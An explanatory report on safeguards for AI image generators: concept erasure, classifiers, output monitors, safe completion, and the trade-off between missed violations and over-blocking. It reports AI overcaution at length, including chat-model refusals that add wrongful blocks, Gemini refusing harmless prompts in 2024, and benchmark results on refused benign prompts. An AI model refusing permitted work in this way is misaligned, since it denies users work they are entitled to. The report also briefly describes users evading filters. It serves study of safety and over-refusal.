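Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove a concept afterwards. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a method from 2023, has become a common baseline. It relies on the way a diffusion model uses text. At each step the model predicts the noise in an unfinished picture, once with the prompt and once without it. The difference between the two predictions shows which way the prompt is pulling the picture. In ordinary generation, as Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) explain in *SafeGuider*, the model exaggerates that pull:

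prediction = O(x, t) + η × (O(x, c, t) − O(x, t))

O is the original model's noise prediction, x the unfinished picture, t the step, c the text and η the strength of the pull. ESD makes a copy of the model, M, and trains it with the sign reversed. If c is the word "nudity", the training objective is to minimise the average of this loss over many unfinished pictures and steps:

loss = ‖M(x, c, t) − target‖²

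target = O(x, t) − η × (O(x, c, t) − O(x, t))

The loss is the squared distance between the copy's prediction and the target. As the loss shrinks, the copy learns to move away from nudity whenever the prompt mentions it. The method needs no new pictures, because the original model supplies the target. *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) describes a related method that trains the model to respond to the word "nudity" as if there were no text. In one example, an ambiguous prompt produced many explicit photographs before training. Afterward, the nudity almost disappeared, but the clothing and background that the prompt implied remained.

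Researchers measure how often the forbidden content appears before and after erasure, and how much erasure damages other pictures. They often measure the damage with two scores. FID compares the overall statistics of two sets of images, and a lower value means they are more alike. The CLIP score estimates how well pictures match their prompts, and higher is better. Zhang and colleagues used both to compare methods that edit Stable Diffusion 1.4 directly. The table gives their results for violent prompts and the damage scores for the same group of experiments.

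| Model | Prompts that produced violent images | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.2% | – | 30.97 |
| Edited with UCE | 37.5% | 16.60 | 29.65 |
| Edited with SPEED | 36.4% | 21.81 | 29.75 |
| Edited with RECE | 20.0% | 23.05 | 28.35 |

RECE removed the most violence but did the most damage by both measures, and one in five violent prompts still worked. Using it to erase copyrighted content or political figures made the model unusable. SPEED reduced the success rate for political figures from 91 to 20 percent but left copyrighted characters about as easy to produce as before. Erased concepts have often been recoverable, even when a method performs well in its own tests.

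### Steering, and what developers report now

Steering is an alternative that guides a single generation without changing the model. OpenAI used it in 2023 with DALL·E 3. When a classifier flagged an image as racy, the system ran the prompt again and used the classifier to guide the new image away from such content. On prompts chosen to bring out unintended racy images, the rate of such images fell to 0.7 percent.

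Newer methods also reduce forbidden content without eliminating it. The best version of the method in *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (2025) steers each step away from whichever harmful concept the unfinished picture most resembles. A nudity detector flagged 5.26 percent of its images, compared with 15.93 percent for ordinary Stable Diffusion. Another version, which steered away only from sexual concepts, made dangerous images more likely, perhaps because lower-quality pictures can look disturbing. Qi and colleagues adjust the encoded prompt until a classifier rates it safe, while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. At most 5.48 percent of attempts to get round their system succeeded, and it still produced an image for every harmless prompt.

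It is unclear how well these results apply to current chatbots. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026), whose method changes a limited set of the model's parameters, still uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 for its main tests, to match earlier work. That model dates from 2022 and is far less capable than the generators in ChatGPT or Gemini.

OpenAI now publishes less about data filtering than it did in 2022. Its 2026 system card for Images 2.5 has only a few sentences on the subject. They mention filters that reduce personal information and classifiers that "help prevent or reduce" the use of harmful material, including sexual content involving minors. The card doesn't include the share of pictures removed or any measurement of side effects.

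Test results in the same card suggest that OpenAI still depends heavily on later checks for sexual content. With one version of Images 2.5, 89.1 percent of prompts written to produce sexual violations ended in a block and only 10.4 percent in a safe picture. For hateful content, 87.7 percent ended in a safe picture. Some of the blocks may have come before the model drew anything, so these figures do not measure what it could draw without safeguards. But 0.52 percent of the sexual prompts produced a violation that the checks missed, so the model can still draw at least some of what OpenAI forbids.

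## Checks on the request, the upload and the finished image

OpenAI's image models can still draw some of what the company forbids, so ChatGPT runs checks every time someone asks for a picture. Each check misses some violations, and a provider gains more from using several if they miss different ones.

### Word lists and text classifiers

The simplest check blocks any request that contains a word from a list of forbidden words. It takes almost no computing power, and anyone can see why it blocked something. But a list that contains "shoot" would block a baker planning a photo shoot for a wedding cake, and any forbidden request that avoided the listed words would get through.

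xAI used this kind of check in Grok. Its filters included classifiers that look for specific key words, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). xAI and its sister company X Corp., which runs the social network X, told the regulator that users had got round Grok's safeguards with seemingly innocuous terms.

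A text classifier trained on labelled examples classifies the request as a whole. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes the company's free model, which scores thirteen categories from 0 to 1. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic decisions to block.

The model is much better at detecting some categories than others. OpenAI measured this with the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier would score 1. On text, the model scored 0.950 for sexual content, 0.875 for violence, 0.790 for hate and 0.637 for threatening harassment. The tests date from the model's release in September 2024, and the scores partly reflect how common each category was in the test data.

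Hate is difficult to detect partly because a classifier can learn to treat the mere name of a group as hateful. OpenAI therefore wrote insulting sentence templates and filled in the subject with either a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or a random object, which made it harmless. Adding 69,000 of these examples raised an earlier version's average score for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

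Text classifiers also perform poorly on wording unlike their training examples. Qi and colleagues tested reworded and disguised prompts against commercial text filters, and success rates ranged from 2 to 99 percent across the tests, so a filter's result against one kind of disguise is a poor predictor of its result against another.

OpenAI has changed how ChatGPT judges prompts. Safety classifiers judged them for Images 2.0 in April 2026, while OpenAI describes policy checks by a large language model for Images 2.5. Such a model can in principle interpret a word in the context of the rest of the request, but it needs more computation.

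### Refusal by the chat model

The chat model decides whether to refuse based on the whole conversation, so it can interpret a request that refers to an earlier picture. The decision comes from the model's own safety training, not from a separate filter. If it refuses, the user gets a written reply and no picture.

A chat model is harder to adjust than a classifier, because the provider cannot simply move a cut-off score. It can also be too cautious. In OpenAI's red-teaming tests of GPT-4o, adding chat-model refusals increased wrongful refusals far more than it reduced violations.

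Developers who use Google's models cannot switch off the model's own refusals along with the other filters. Google Cloud lists model refusal separately from its safety filters. A refusal usually arrives as ordinary text, whereas the filters return a reason code. TKR_Josh, in *Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (nano-banana) Safety Filtering Problem*, a post on Google's developer forum, reported that Gemini still rejected requests with every adjustable filter turned off, sometimes just after replying that it would make the picture. This is one user's report, but it fits Google's description.

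### Matching and classifying uploads

For uploaded pictures, the most dependable check is a comparison with known CSAM. OpenAI uses Safer, a tool from the child safety organisation Thorn. When a match is confirmed, OpenAI rejects the upload, bans the account and reports the match to the American National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). xAI told the Canadian regulator that it uses NCMEC's database and other lists of digital fingerprints.

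A match is strong evidence, but matching finds only pictures already on a list, and a generator rarely reproduces one of those exactly. OpenAI therefore also runs a Thorn classifier that looks for unlisted abuse material in uploads and finished images, and another classifier that blocks generated sexual content involving minors. Unlike a match, a classifier's result is an estimate, and the classifier can wrongly flag an innocent family photograph.

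Other classifiers determine which rules apply to an upload. The one that enforced ChatGPT's 2025 ban on editing photographs of children detected people much more reliably than it judged their age. It recognised 99 percent of 2,033 photorealistic people, but correctly labelled only 77.6 percent of the 919 adults among them, leaving about 206 with a wrong label. Since it wrongly labelled about 270 pictures as children, at least 50 or so of those must have shown no photorealistic person. Some may have been drawings.

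Even a perfect classifier of this kind could establish only that a photograph shows an adult, not whether the requested edit is acceptable.

### Reading the picture and the instruction together

For Images 2.5, OpenAI added a check that analyzes uploaded images and prompts together to detect malicious edits. OpenAI gives no separate results for this check, but outside researchers have measured how far earlier editing systems took the picture into account.

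Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, collected 660 pictures, half safe and half unsafe, spread evenly over 11 categories of risk. They paired every picture with the same nine instructions. Three were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness; three reduced harm, such as blurring private details; and three asked for something harmful. Because safe and unsafe pictures came with identical instructions, any difference in how a system treated them had to come from the pictures.

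The researchers ran all 5,940 pairs on four systems. They used a Gemini model and a small GPT Image model through the companies' developer services. They tested Alibaba's editor Qwen twice, once as an online service and once as an open-weight model on their own computers.

| System | Harmful edits blocked | Neutral edits to unsafe pictures blocked | Benign edits blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 87.1% | 24.2% | 14.0% |
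| GPT Image | 81.6% | 22.4% | 11.5% |
| Qwen, online service | 7.2% | 12.0% | 4.7% |
| Qwen, run locally | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Benign edits here are neutral edits to safe pictures and edits that make any picture less harmful. A good system would block few benign edits and most harmful ones.

Gemini and GPT Image filtered edits mainly by the wording of the instruction. When the instruction was harmful, Gemini allowed 13.1 percent of edits to safe pictures and 12.7 percent to unsafe ones, and the gap for GPT Image was even smaller. The picture mattered more when the instruction was neutral. Gemini then allowed 89.4 percent of edits to safe pictures and 75.8 percent to unsafe ones. GPT Image blocked every request with one of the harmful instructions but allowed a third of those with another, although OpenAI's moderation model had given both instructions the same score. Yang and colleagues suspect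 that particular words set off the filter.

Sexual content was the main exception. GPT Image allowed 60.4 percent of edits to safe pictures in that category but 14.8 percent of edits to unsafe ones. For hate, it allowed a slightly larger share of edits to unsafe pictures (68.1 percent) than to safe ones (65.9 percent). The researchers point out that developers have been building nudity classifiers for more than a decade, whereas hateful meaning depends more on context.

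Gemini failed less often than three times in four, despite its result of 24.2 percent. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that brightening a violent photograph may do no new harm. They also took their category definitions from OpenAI's 2022 content policy, which counts pictures of politicians as a risk. ChatGPT has been allowed to draw adult politicians since 2025, so a system that crops a photograph of one is usually behaving correctly. The result for hateful pictures is more worrying, because improving the quality of a hateful image can help it spread.

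Gemini and GPT Image also each blocked about a fifth of the edits that would have made unsafe pictures less harmful. Someone who wants to hide a victim's injuries in a news photograph could easily be refused. On 200 everyday photographs, Gemini blocked only 3.6 percent of benign edits and GPT Image only 0.7 percent.

The study covers models from 2025 and records only whether a system returned a picture, not whether the picture was harmful. The combined analysis in Images 2.5 may have reduced the weakness the study found, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did, because OpenAI's published figures do not report results for edits of uploaded photographs separately.

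### Judging the finished image

Ordinary image classifiers have little information about a finished picture's context. In OpenAI's documentation for its free moderation model, a still from a war film scores 0.86 for violence. OpenAI generally allows fictional violence in ChatGPT, so a filter that blocked images based on this score alone would be stricter than the policy.

The same model checks only text for hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors. If a developer submits a picture without text, the model returns a score of 0 for those categories, which a careless developer could take as a sign that the picture is safe.

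Since March 2025, ChatGPT has checked finished pictures with a more capable model, a reasoning model that OpenAI calls a monitor. It accepts images and text, and works through the content policy before deciding. OpenAI trained it to work directly from safety specifications written by people, according to the company's launch post, which Diffus reposted. This should suit rules with exceptions. For instance, OpenAI allows hateful symbols in educational settings, and the monitor has to look at the rest of the picture to tell a swastika on a museum display case from one on a recruitment poster.

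In Images 2.0 and 2.5, the monitor runs twice. It first checks all the text and images that go into the generator and stops the process if any of them breaks the policy. It then checks the finished image before the user sees it. Running a large model on every image adds to the cost.

The monitor must also check text inside pictures, because Images 2.0 can produce dense, accurate text. When OpenAI asked the model for infographics about making dangerous substances such as toxins, a bioweapons expert judged that a limited number were accurate enough that they might help a novice. OpenAI then wrote a version of its biological risk policy for images and tested the monitor on 772 relevant pictures. It reports that the monitor's recall and precision were comparable to those of its text checks, but doesn't give the figures.

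### Drawing an acceptable version instead

A block leaves the user without an image, and someone who meant no harm may not know what to change. In a safe completion, the model carries out the acceptable part of the request and leaves out the rest. If someone asks for a gory battle scene, the model might draw soldiers, smoke and mud but no open wounds.

Developers build safe completion into the model's own behaviour, either through training or through the way the model generates output. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with rewriting by a separate component, in which a filter flags an answer, another model writes a replacement, and the filter checks the replacement.

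OpenAI trained the thinking mode of Images 2.0 to turn forbidden requests into safe ones, a method called safe completion. On prompts designed to produce violations, 6.7 percent of the pictures made in thinking mode broke the policy, compared with 22.0 percent in standard mode. OpenAI attributes the difference to this training.

The method works better for some subjects than others. In the tests of Images 2.5, 90.4 percent of political prompts led to a safe picture, while most sexual prompts were blocked. A political request often has an acceptable version, such as the same politician giving an ordinary speech, but a request for pornography usually has little left once the sexual content is removed. Prompts about violent and nonviolent wrongdoing also mostly led to safe pictures, but 2.86 percent produced a violation that would have reached the user, the highest rate in any category.

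However, a high share of safe pictures does not prove that safe completion is working, because some hostile prompts fail to produce what their writers intended. Even in standard mode, 78 percent of the pictures Images 2.0 made from these hostile prompts were acceptable.

### How much two checks catch together

OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 shows how far a prompt check and an image check make up for each other's mistakes. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to decide which pictures were violations. OpenAI then worked out which violations each check would have caught.

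| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images made | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violations | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Expected to be missed by both if errors were independent | 2.9% | 12.0% |

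The last row is a calculation from OpenAI's figures. In standard mode, the image check missed 12.7 percent of the violations and the prompt check missed 22.8 percent. If a miss by one check made a miss by the other no more likely, the share that both missed would be the product of the two:

0.127 × 0.228 = 0.029

If the two checks' misses were independent, about 20 of the 685 violations (2.9 percent) would get past both. In the test 27 did, which suggests that some violations are difficult for both checks. The prompt check caught 78 percent of the violations that the image check caught, but only 69 percent of those that the image check missed. Still, seven more images than expected is close to what chance alone could produce.

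The second check was worth having because it caught 60 of the 87 violations that the image check missed. A third check might not do as well, even if it caught 80 percent of all violations. If its errors were independent of the others, only about 5 of the remaining 27 violations would get through. But two different checks have already missed those 27, and the new one might catch only half of them, leaving 13 or 14. When a provider considers adding a check, the check's recall on violations that currently get through matters more than its overall recall.

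False blocks also add up, so two checks that each wrongly block 2 percent of allowed requests can together block up to 4 percent of them. The card shows the benefit of a second check, but OpenAI does not report how many of the 2,427 acceptable pictures from the standard-mode test its checks would have blocked.

In thinking mode, the two checks together caught only 87.5 percent of the violations, because each check was worse at catching them, not because both tended to miss the same ones. The image check missed 23.1 percent and the prompt check missed 52.2 percent. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 12 percent, close to the 12.5 percent observed. Safe completion had probably already dealt with the most obvious requests, leaving subtler violations. Thinking mode may also add material from its web searches that never appears in the prompt.

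Violations that both checks missed made up 0.87 percent of images in standard mode and 0.84 percent in thinking mode. Recall was much lower in thinking mode, but the model also drew violations much less often, so either measure alone would give a misleading picture of the mode's safety. The comparison is slightly uneven because OpenAI ran the prompts more than once in thinking mode to collect enough violations.

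### Where to put a filter

A provider that can run only one filter, or wants to limit false blocks, has to choose between checking the request and checking the result. Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire compared these options for text chat, using 1,250 short exchanges, many deliberately harmful. People labelled the requests and answers. The researchers counted an answer as useful if it was harmless, relevant and shown to the user.

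| Placement | Useful answers | Harmful answers shown |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 94.0% | 3.68% |
| Request only | 47.84% | 1.28% |
| Answer only | 85.68% | 2.40% |
| Both | 45.84% | 0.96% |
| Answer only, with rewriting | 95.04% | 2.40% |

Filtering requests nearly halved the share of useful answers. The chat model could already handle many of the alarming requests safely, so blocking those requests in advance stopped good replies without preventing any harm. On a public set of 5,654 prompts, with a different filter and chat model, the filter placements ranked in the same order but the gaps were smaller. With a filter on answers only, 92.55 percent of answers were useful, compared with 84.31 percent with a filter on requests only.

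Rewriting recovered nearly all the blocked answers. Users would have seen 117 of the rewritten answers, and human reviewers judged all of these safe and relevant. In a separate review, however, some rewrites on subjects close to self-harm had dropped information about where to find help. Rewriting also cannot repair answers that the filter overlooks, and the filter never flagged 30 of the 46 harmful answers that the unfiltered model gave.

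The reasoning probably applies partly to images, since many prompts that look forbidden lead to acceptable pictures. It should apply best to a model with good safe completion, which can answer an alarming request safely by itself. But blocking a finished picture generally wastes more computation than blocking a finished paragraph. Hu and colleagues also warn that a check on the answer cannot undo an action the system has already taken. If a chatbot posts its pictures publicly, the output check has to finish first.

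A provider that will accept almost no harmful results may still need both filters. Blocking many acceptable pictures to miss slightly fewer harmful ones may be reasonable when filtering for CSAM, but it probably is not for cartoons of politicians.

### Suspending the account

A user whose request fails can try again. In the standard-mode test of Images 2.0, 0.87 percent of attempts ended in a violation that both checks missed. If every attempt had the same independent chance of this, a person who tried 100 times would have a 58 percent chance of getting at least one forbidden picture.

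The checks would also catch about 21 violations during those 100 attempts, and the provider could use this record to decide when to suspend the account. If it did so at the fifth catch, the chance that at least one violation would get through first would be 1 − 0.961⁵, or about 18 percent, since the checks catch 96.1 percent of violations. These figures are probably too optimistic because real users learn from refusals, but they show why a history of attempts can reveal more than any single request.

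Counting flags alone would be unfair to people who make many pictures. If a filter wrongly blocks 2 percent of acceptable requests, an illustrator who makes 500 acceptable requests will get about ten flags. For biological misuse, OpenAI combines automated systems with human reviewers, uses the image monitor's results as one signal, and suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern. X Corp. told the Canadian regulator that it had suspended users for repeated or egregious violations and reported some to the police or other authorities.

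Suspension comes only after the first attempts, cannot address violations that no check noticed, and may not stop the user from opening another account. xAI limits how many requests people can send without logging in, partly so that misuse will be tied to an account it can close. Moon (2026) reports in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* that the company also sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children.

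### What Google and xAI disclose

Google's safety filters can block either the prompt or the finished picture, but its public documentation for developers gives little detail about how they classify content. Google Cloud publishes a list of codes that show the reason for a block. The codes cover sexual, violent and hateful content in both prompts and pictures, but "dangerous" content, personal information and vulgar language only in prompts. The list gives no error rates and describes the service for developers, so the Gemini app may work differently.

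Imagen, a separate Google image generator, also filters uploaded pictures and lets developers choose how strict the filters are, according to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*. Developers can also stop it from generating people or faces, according to its *Configure Responsible AI safety settings*. A children's book publisher can therefore choose a stricter setting than a company that makes film posters.

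Even a loose filter setting can produce odd refusals. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a post on Google's developer forum, an app developer reports setting the filter to block only high-risk content. The filter still rejected a portrait of John Smith, a determined-looking man in a suit. It returned the error code that Google lists for a photorealistic celebrity in a prompt. The filter may have reacted to the name, which is common and shared by several well-known people.

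xAI has revealed some of its methods mainly because a regulator asked. Besides key words and lists of known CSAM, it described filters on both requests and finished images. After the mass undressing of real people on X in January 2026, it told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that Grok had become better at recognising requests to remove or alter clothing and at detecting images of minors. It was also developing a check that would take the context of a prompt into account, which suggests that the existing checks made limited use of it.

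In June 2026 the commissioner concluded that X Corp. and xAI had not demonstrated that their safeguards were effective. X Corp. said that its changes had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but did not say from what number. xAI gave no figures for Grok's own website and app. The two companies have promised the regulator quarterly statistics and an annual outside audit.

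Grok's checks have differed depending on where people use it, so figures for X alone would not be enough. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that in January, Grok's website and app could still produce full nudity and sexual acts after xAI had tightened the checks on X. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's AI companies in November, alleging that the companies had misled consumers about Grok's safeguards, according to Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026). Both cases are unresolved.

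## What is lost when filters block too much

Regulators want xAI to make Grok's filters catch more. A provider can usually do this by blocking more doubtful requests, but many of those will be legitimate. How many wrongful refusals it should accept depends on how much worse it is to allow a harmful request than to refuse a legitimate one.

### When blocking is worth the risk of a mistake

Suppose a filter estimates that a request has a probability p of being a violation. Call the cost of a false block C_f and the cost of a miss C_m. If the provider blocks the request, it makes a mistake only when the policy allowed it, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_f. If it passes the request, the expected cost is p × C_m. Blocking is cheaper when

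(1 − p) × C_f < p × C_m

Adding p × C_f to both sides gives C_f < p × (C_f + C_m). The provider should therefore block when

p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

If missing a violation is 19 times as bad as blocking a harmless request, the provider should block any request whose chance of being a violation is above 1 / (1 + 19), or 5 percent. That includes requests with a 6 percent chance, even though 94 of every 100 such requests are harmless. Low precision therefore does not prove that a provider has set its filter badly.

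The threshold for blocking an image should differ between categories. Letting through a sexual image of a child is so much worse than refusing a birthday card that even a very small probability of such an image justifies a block. For a rude cartoon of a minister, wrongly blocking it may be about as bad as wrongly allowing it, and the provider should then block only if a violation is more likely than not.

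Deciding how to weigh the harm from each kind of error is harder than the algebra, because no common unit covers both a wrongly blocked poster and a humiliated classmate. A provider that counts only its own losses may also choose a different threshold from one that counts everybody's. And a classifier's score is not necessarily a probability. Of the requests that score 0.05, 1 percent might be violations, or 20 percent, so the provider has to check the actual rate before it can use the formula.

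### Rare violations, millions of false blocks

Because violations are rare, a large provider's filter can wrongly block millions of requests. In an invented example, a provider receives 3 billion requests, which is less than OpenAI's weekly total of images, and 0.1 percent of them are violations. Its filter catches 97 percent of violations, close to the recall that OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) reports for Images 2.0. It also wrongly blocks 1 percent of allowed requests, or about 30 million.

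| Illustration | Requests |
|---|---|
| Violations | 3,000,000 |
| Violations caught | 2,910,000 |
| Violations missed | 90,000 |
| Allowed requests wrongly blocked | 29,970,000 |

Only about 9 percent of the blocks are correct. The filter wrongly blocks about ten requests for every violation it stops, so it is better than no filter only if missing a violation does more than ten times as much harm as a false block. That is easily true of a fake nude of a real person, but probably not of a tasteless joke. Raising recall from 97 to 99 percent would stop another 60,000 violations, while halving the rate of false blocks would let through about 15 million more legitimate requests.

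Test results can hide overblocking, as they did for the classifier that enforced ChatGPT's 2025 ban on editing photographs of children. It scored a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.97 on a test set in which more than a quarter of the pictures showed photorealistic children. OpenAI had tuned it to treat adults whose age was unclear as children, and it probably mislabelled about a fifth of the adults in the set as children.

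If only one in ten uploaded photographs of people showed a child, then in 1,000 photographs the classifier would correctly label 97 children and wrongly label about 180 adults as children, a precision of 35 percent. It might do better in practice if OpenAI's test included many young-looking adults.

Blocking a harmless edit does not count as over-blocking if the ban covered that edit. A provider can therefore lower its measured rate of over-blocking by banning more, even though this gives users no pictures they could not get before.

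### Why OpenAI's tests point in different directions

OpenAI's March 2025 system card is unusual because it measures over-blocking as well as safety. OpenAI used three test sets to compare its checks with and without refusals by the chat model. A perfect system would score 1 both for safety and for avoiding over-blocking.

| Test set | Safe, checks only | Safe, with chat-model refusals | Not over-blocked, checks only | Not over-blocked, with chat-model refusals |
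|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming by outside testers | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Automated red teaming | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Realistic prompts | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

OpenAI does not make clear whether both scores cover the same conversations. If they do, chat-model refusals added about five wrongful refusals for each violation they prevented in the outside testers' set, more than 11 in automated red teaming, and one on realistic prompts. The changes on realistic prompts were 0.3 points, which could be due to chance, and OpenAI does not give the number of prompts.

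The extra refusals appear to block many permitted requests in the red-teaming results but almost none among the realistic prompts, probably because red teamers work close to the limits of the policy. Even their permitted requests tend to involve wounds, weapons or swastikas, so a cautious chat model often refuses them. Most people ask for images that are clearly allowed, and a more cautious model generates those just as readily.

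Both results can be right, because they describe different users. A parent designing party invitations will rarely notice the extra refusals. A war illustrator or a teacher of twentieth-century history makes requests more like the red teamers' and will probably notice the refusals often, but an average over all users hides this difference. In the automated tests, the chat model's refusals lowered the over-blocking score by 6.8 points for violent, abusive or hateful imagery, 2.6 for instructions for illicit activities and 1.6 for erotic content.

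The realistic set also has weaknesses. It contained only text prompts, so it doesn't cover edits to uploaded photographs. About 7 percent of its results were unsafe, which seems far too high for ordinary use and suggests that sensitive subjects were over-represented. Even a small change matters at this scale, since 0.3 percent of 3 billion requests is 9 million.

OpenAI has not kept up this kind of reporting. Its card for Images 2.5 includes no measure of how often the system blocks requests it should allow.

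### Gemini's pause on pictures of people

In early February 2024, Google let users of its Gemini app generate pictures of people. It switched the feature off on 22 February. Gizmodo (2024) reported that Gemini had drawn Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that users complained it apparently refused to draw white people. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that the historically inaccurate pictures spread widely that week.

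Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president then responsible for search at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He described two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players probably does not want them all to have the same ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model also became "way more cautious than we intended" over time and refused some harmless prompts completely.

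Raghavan does not explain whether the tuning changed the model itself or added hidden instructions to what users typed. DALL·E 3 shows how hidden instructions can work. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, collected rewritten prompts from three commercial systems. DALL·E 3 turned "a family" into a picnic with an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children. That is a reasonable reading of such an open request, but the same rewriting applied to a request for German soldiers in 1943 would produce pictures like Gemini's. On most chat websites users cannot see the rewritten prompt, so they cannot tell why the picture is wrong.

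Only the excessive caution was a case of blocking too much. OpenAI later tested for historically inaccurate pictures with prompts such as "the founding fathers", which describe people whose appearance is known from history. GPT-4o's pictures matched the expected attributes 97 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for DALL·E 3.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some of the responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised more testing before launches, according to an NPR report published by Michigan Public (2024). Until the feature returned, Gemini refused all requests for pictures of people, including the football players and dog walkers Raghavan used as examples of ordinary requests. Google's tuning to avoid offence had been too crude, and suspending the feature blocked far more pictures than the original refusals had.

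### What benchmarks of over-blocking measure

Measuring over-blocking requires prompts that look dangerous but are harmless. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first large collection of these for image generators, with 4,600 prompts in nine categories. One is a request for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy buildings in the video game Minecraft. The researchers used a Gemini model to write the prompts and discard harmful ones, then kept mainly those that another model, Chameleon, tended to refuse. They also made 1,785 harmful counterparts.

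The researchers tested five systems on about 200 prompts per category, except for ChatGPT, which they tested on 100. A response to a harmful prompt counted as safe if the system refused or produced a harmless picture, according to a majority of three AI judges.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro, strictest setting | 35.9% | 62.2% |
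| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| DALL·E 3, developer service | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a safety checker | 2.0% | 19.5% |

Systems that handled harmful prompts more safely generally refused more harmless ones. The rank correlation between safety and refusal of harmless prompts was 0.898, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Cheng and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off, but in their results the developer version of DALL·E 3 refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro and also handled more harmful ones safely. A provider with a poor filter can therefore improve on both measures before it has to choose between them.

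In the category of illegal activities, some filters also refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones, a mistake that no trade-off could justify. ChatGPT refused 74 percent of the harmless prompts and 67 percent of the harmful ones, while FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5 percent and 58.4 percent. In one pair of prompts, a system refused a video game scene about drug smuggling but accepted the realistic version.

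ChatGPT refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts as the developer service, although both used DALL·E 3. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI set stricter filters for the general public. The chat model's own refusals could also explain part of the gap.

The researchers selected prompts that another model tended to refuse, so these percentages don't estimate how often filters fail in everyday use. Some of the refusals may also have followed the provider's policy. *OVERT* treats educational use of copyrighted material as harmless, for example, but a provider may forbid it. In that case, the user's loss results from the policy rather than from a filter error.

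Rewording the prompts reduced refusals in some systems, but often changed the request. After another model reworded the harmless prompts about illegal activities, ChatGPT's refusals fell from 74 to 3 percent, but only 44 percent of the new prompts kept the original meaning. *SafeEditor* (2025) describes a method that instead edits the finished picture in up to three rounds and rejects it only if it is still unsafe. The method rejected fewer harmless pictures than the filters did in the same tests.

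Filters have continued to block harmless requests since the 2025 models. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) presents a filter that stops an image partway through generation, and reports that the filter still mistakes some of the harmless *OVERT* prompts for violations, particularly with Stable Diffusion 3.5.

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a newer test of stereotypes, tested image generators with requests for everyday scenes to see which kinds of people they would draw. It also happened to show a large gap between providers in how often they returned no image. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned none for 21.2 percent of the requests, including 44.0 percent of those in the race category and 29.9 percent of those in the religion category. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned none for 0.3 percent.

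Dai and colleagues print four of the refused prompts, and none contains slurs, sex or violence. They attribute the refusals to the combination of a word for a group of people with a request to describe that group. That explanation fits a prompt about how society perceives Brahmins, but not one about a bartender "being described after taking a customer's order". The model sometimes answered in text, so it may have treated some of these oddly worded prompts as questions. But GPT Image 2 produced images for nearly all of them, so the wording cannot be the whole explanation.

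### Whose requests fail most often

Image classifiers have often mistaken ordinary pictures of women for sexual content. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three nudity classifiers on more than 22,000 harmless photographs of people from two collections. On one collection, a classifier LAION released with its dataset flagged 18.5 percent of the pictures of women and 0.7 percent of the pictures of men. Many of the women were eating, playing sport or posing for the camera.

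The size of the gap depended on the classifier and the photographs. On the second collection, the same classifier flagged 5.1 percent of the women and 0.8 percent of the men. Stable Diffusion 1.5's safety checker flagged 5.5 percent of the women and 4.1 percent of the men on the first collection, and almost equal shares of each on the second. It also reacted to sausages, bananas and doughnuts.

Leu and colleagues masked parts of each picture and found that women's faces influenced the LAION classifier more than men's bare torsos did. The classifier flagged few men, and many of those had features that people associate with femininity. Stable Diffusion's checker flagged 9.1 percent of the pictures of children, more than twice the rate for adults aged 30 to 64. Many of these children were babies without clothes or in nappies.

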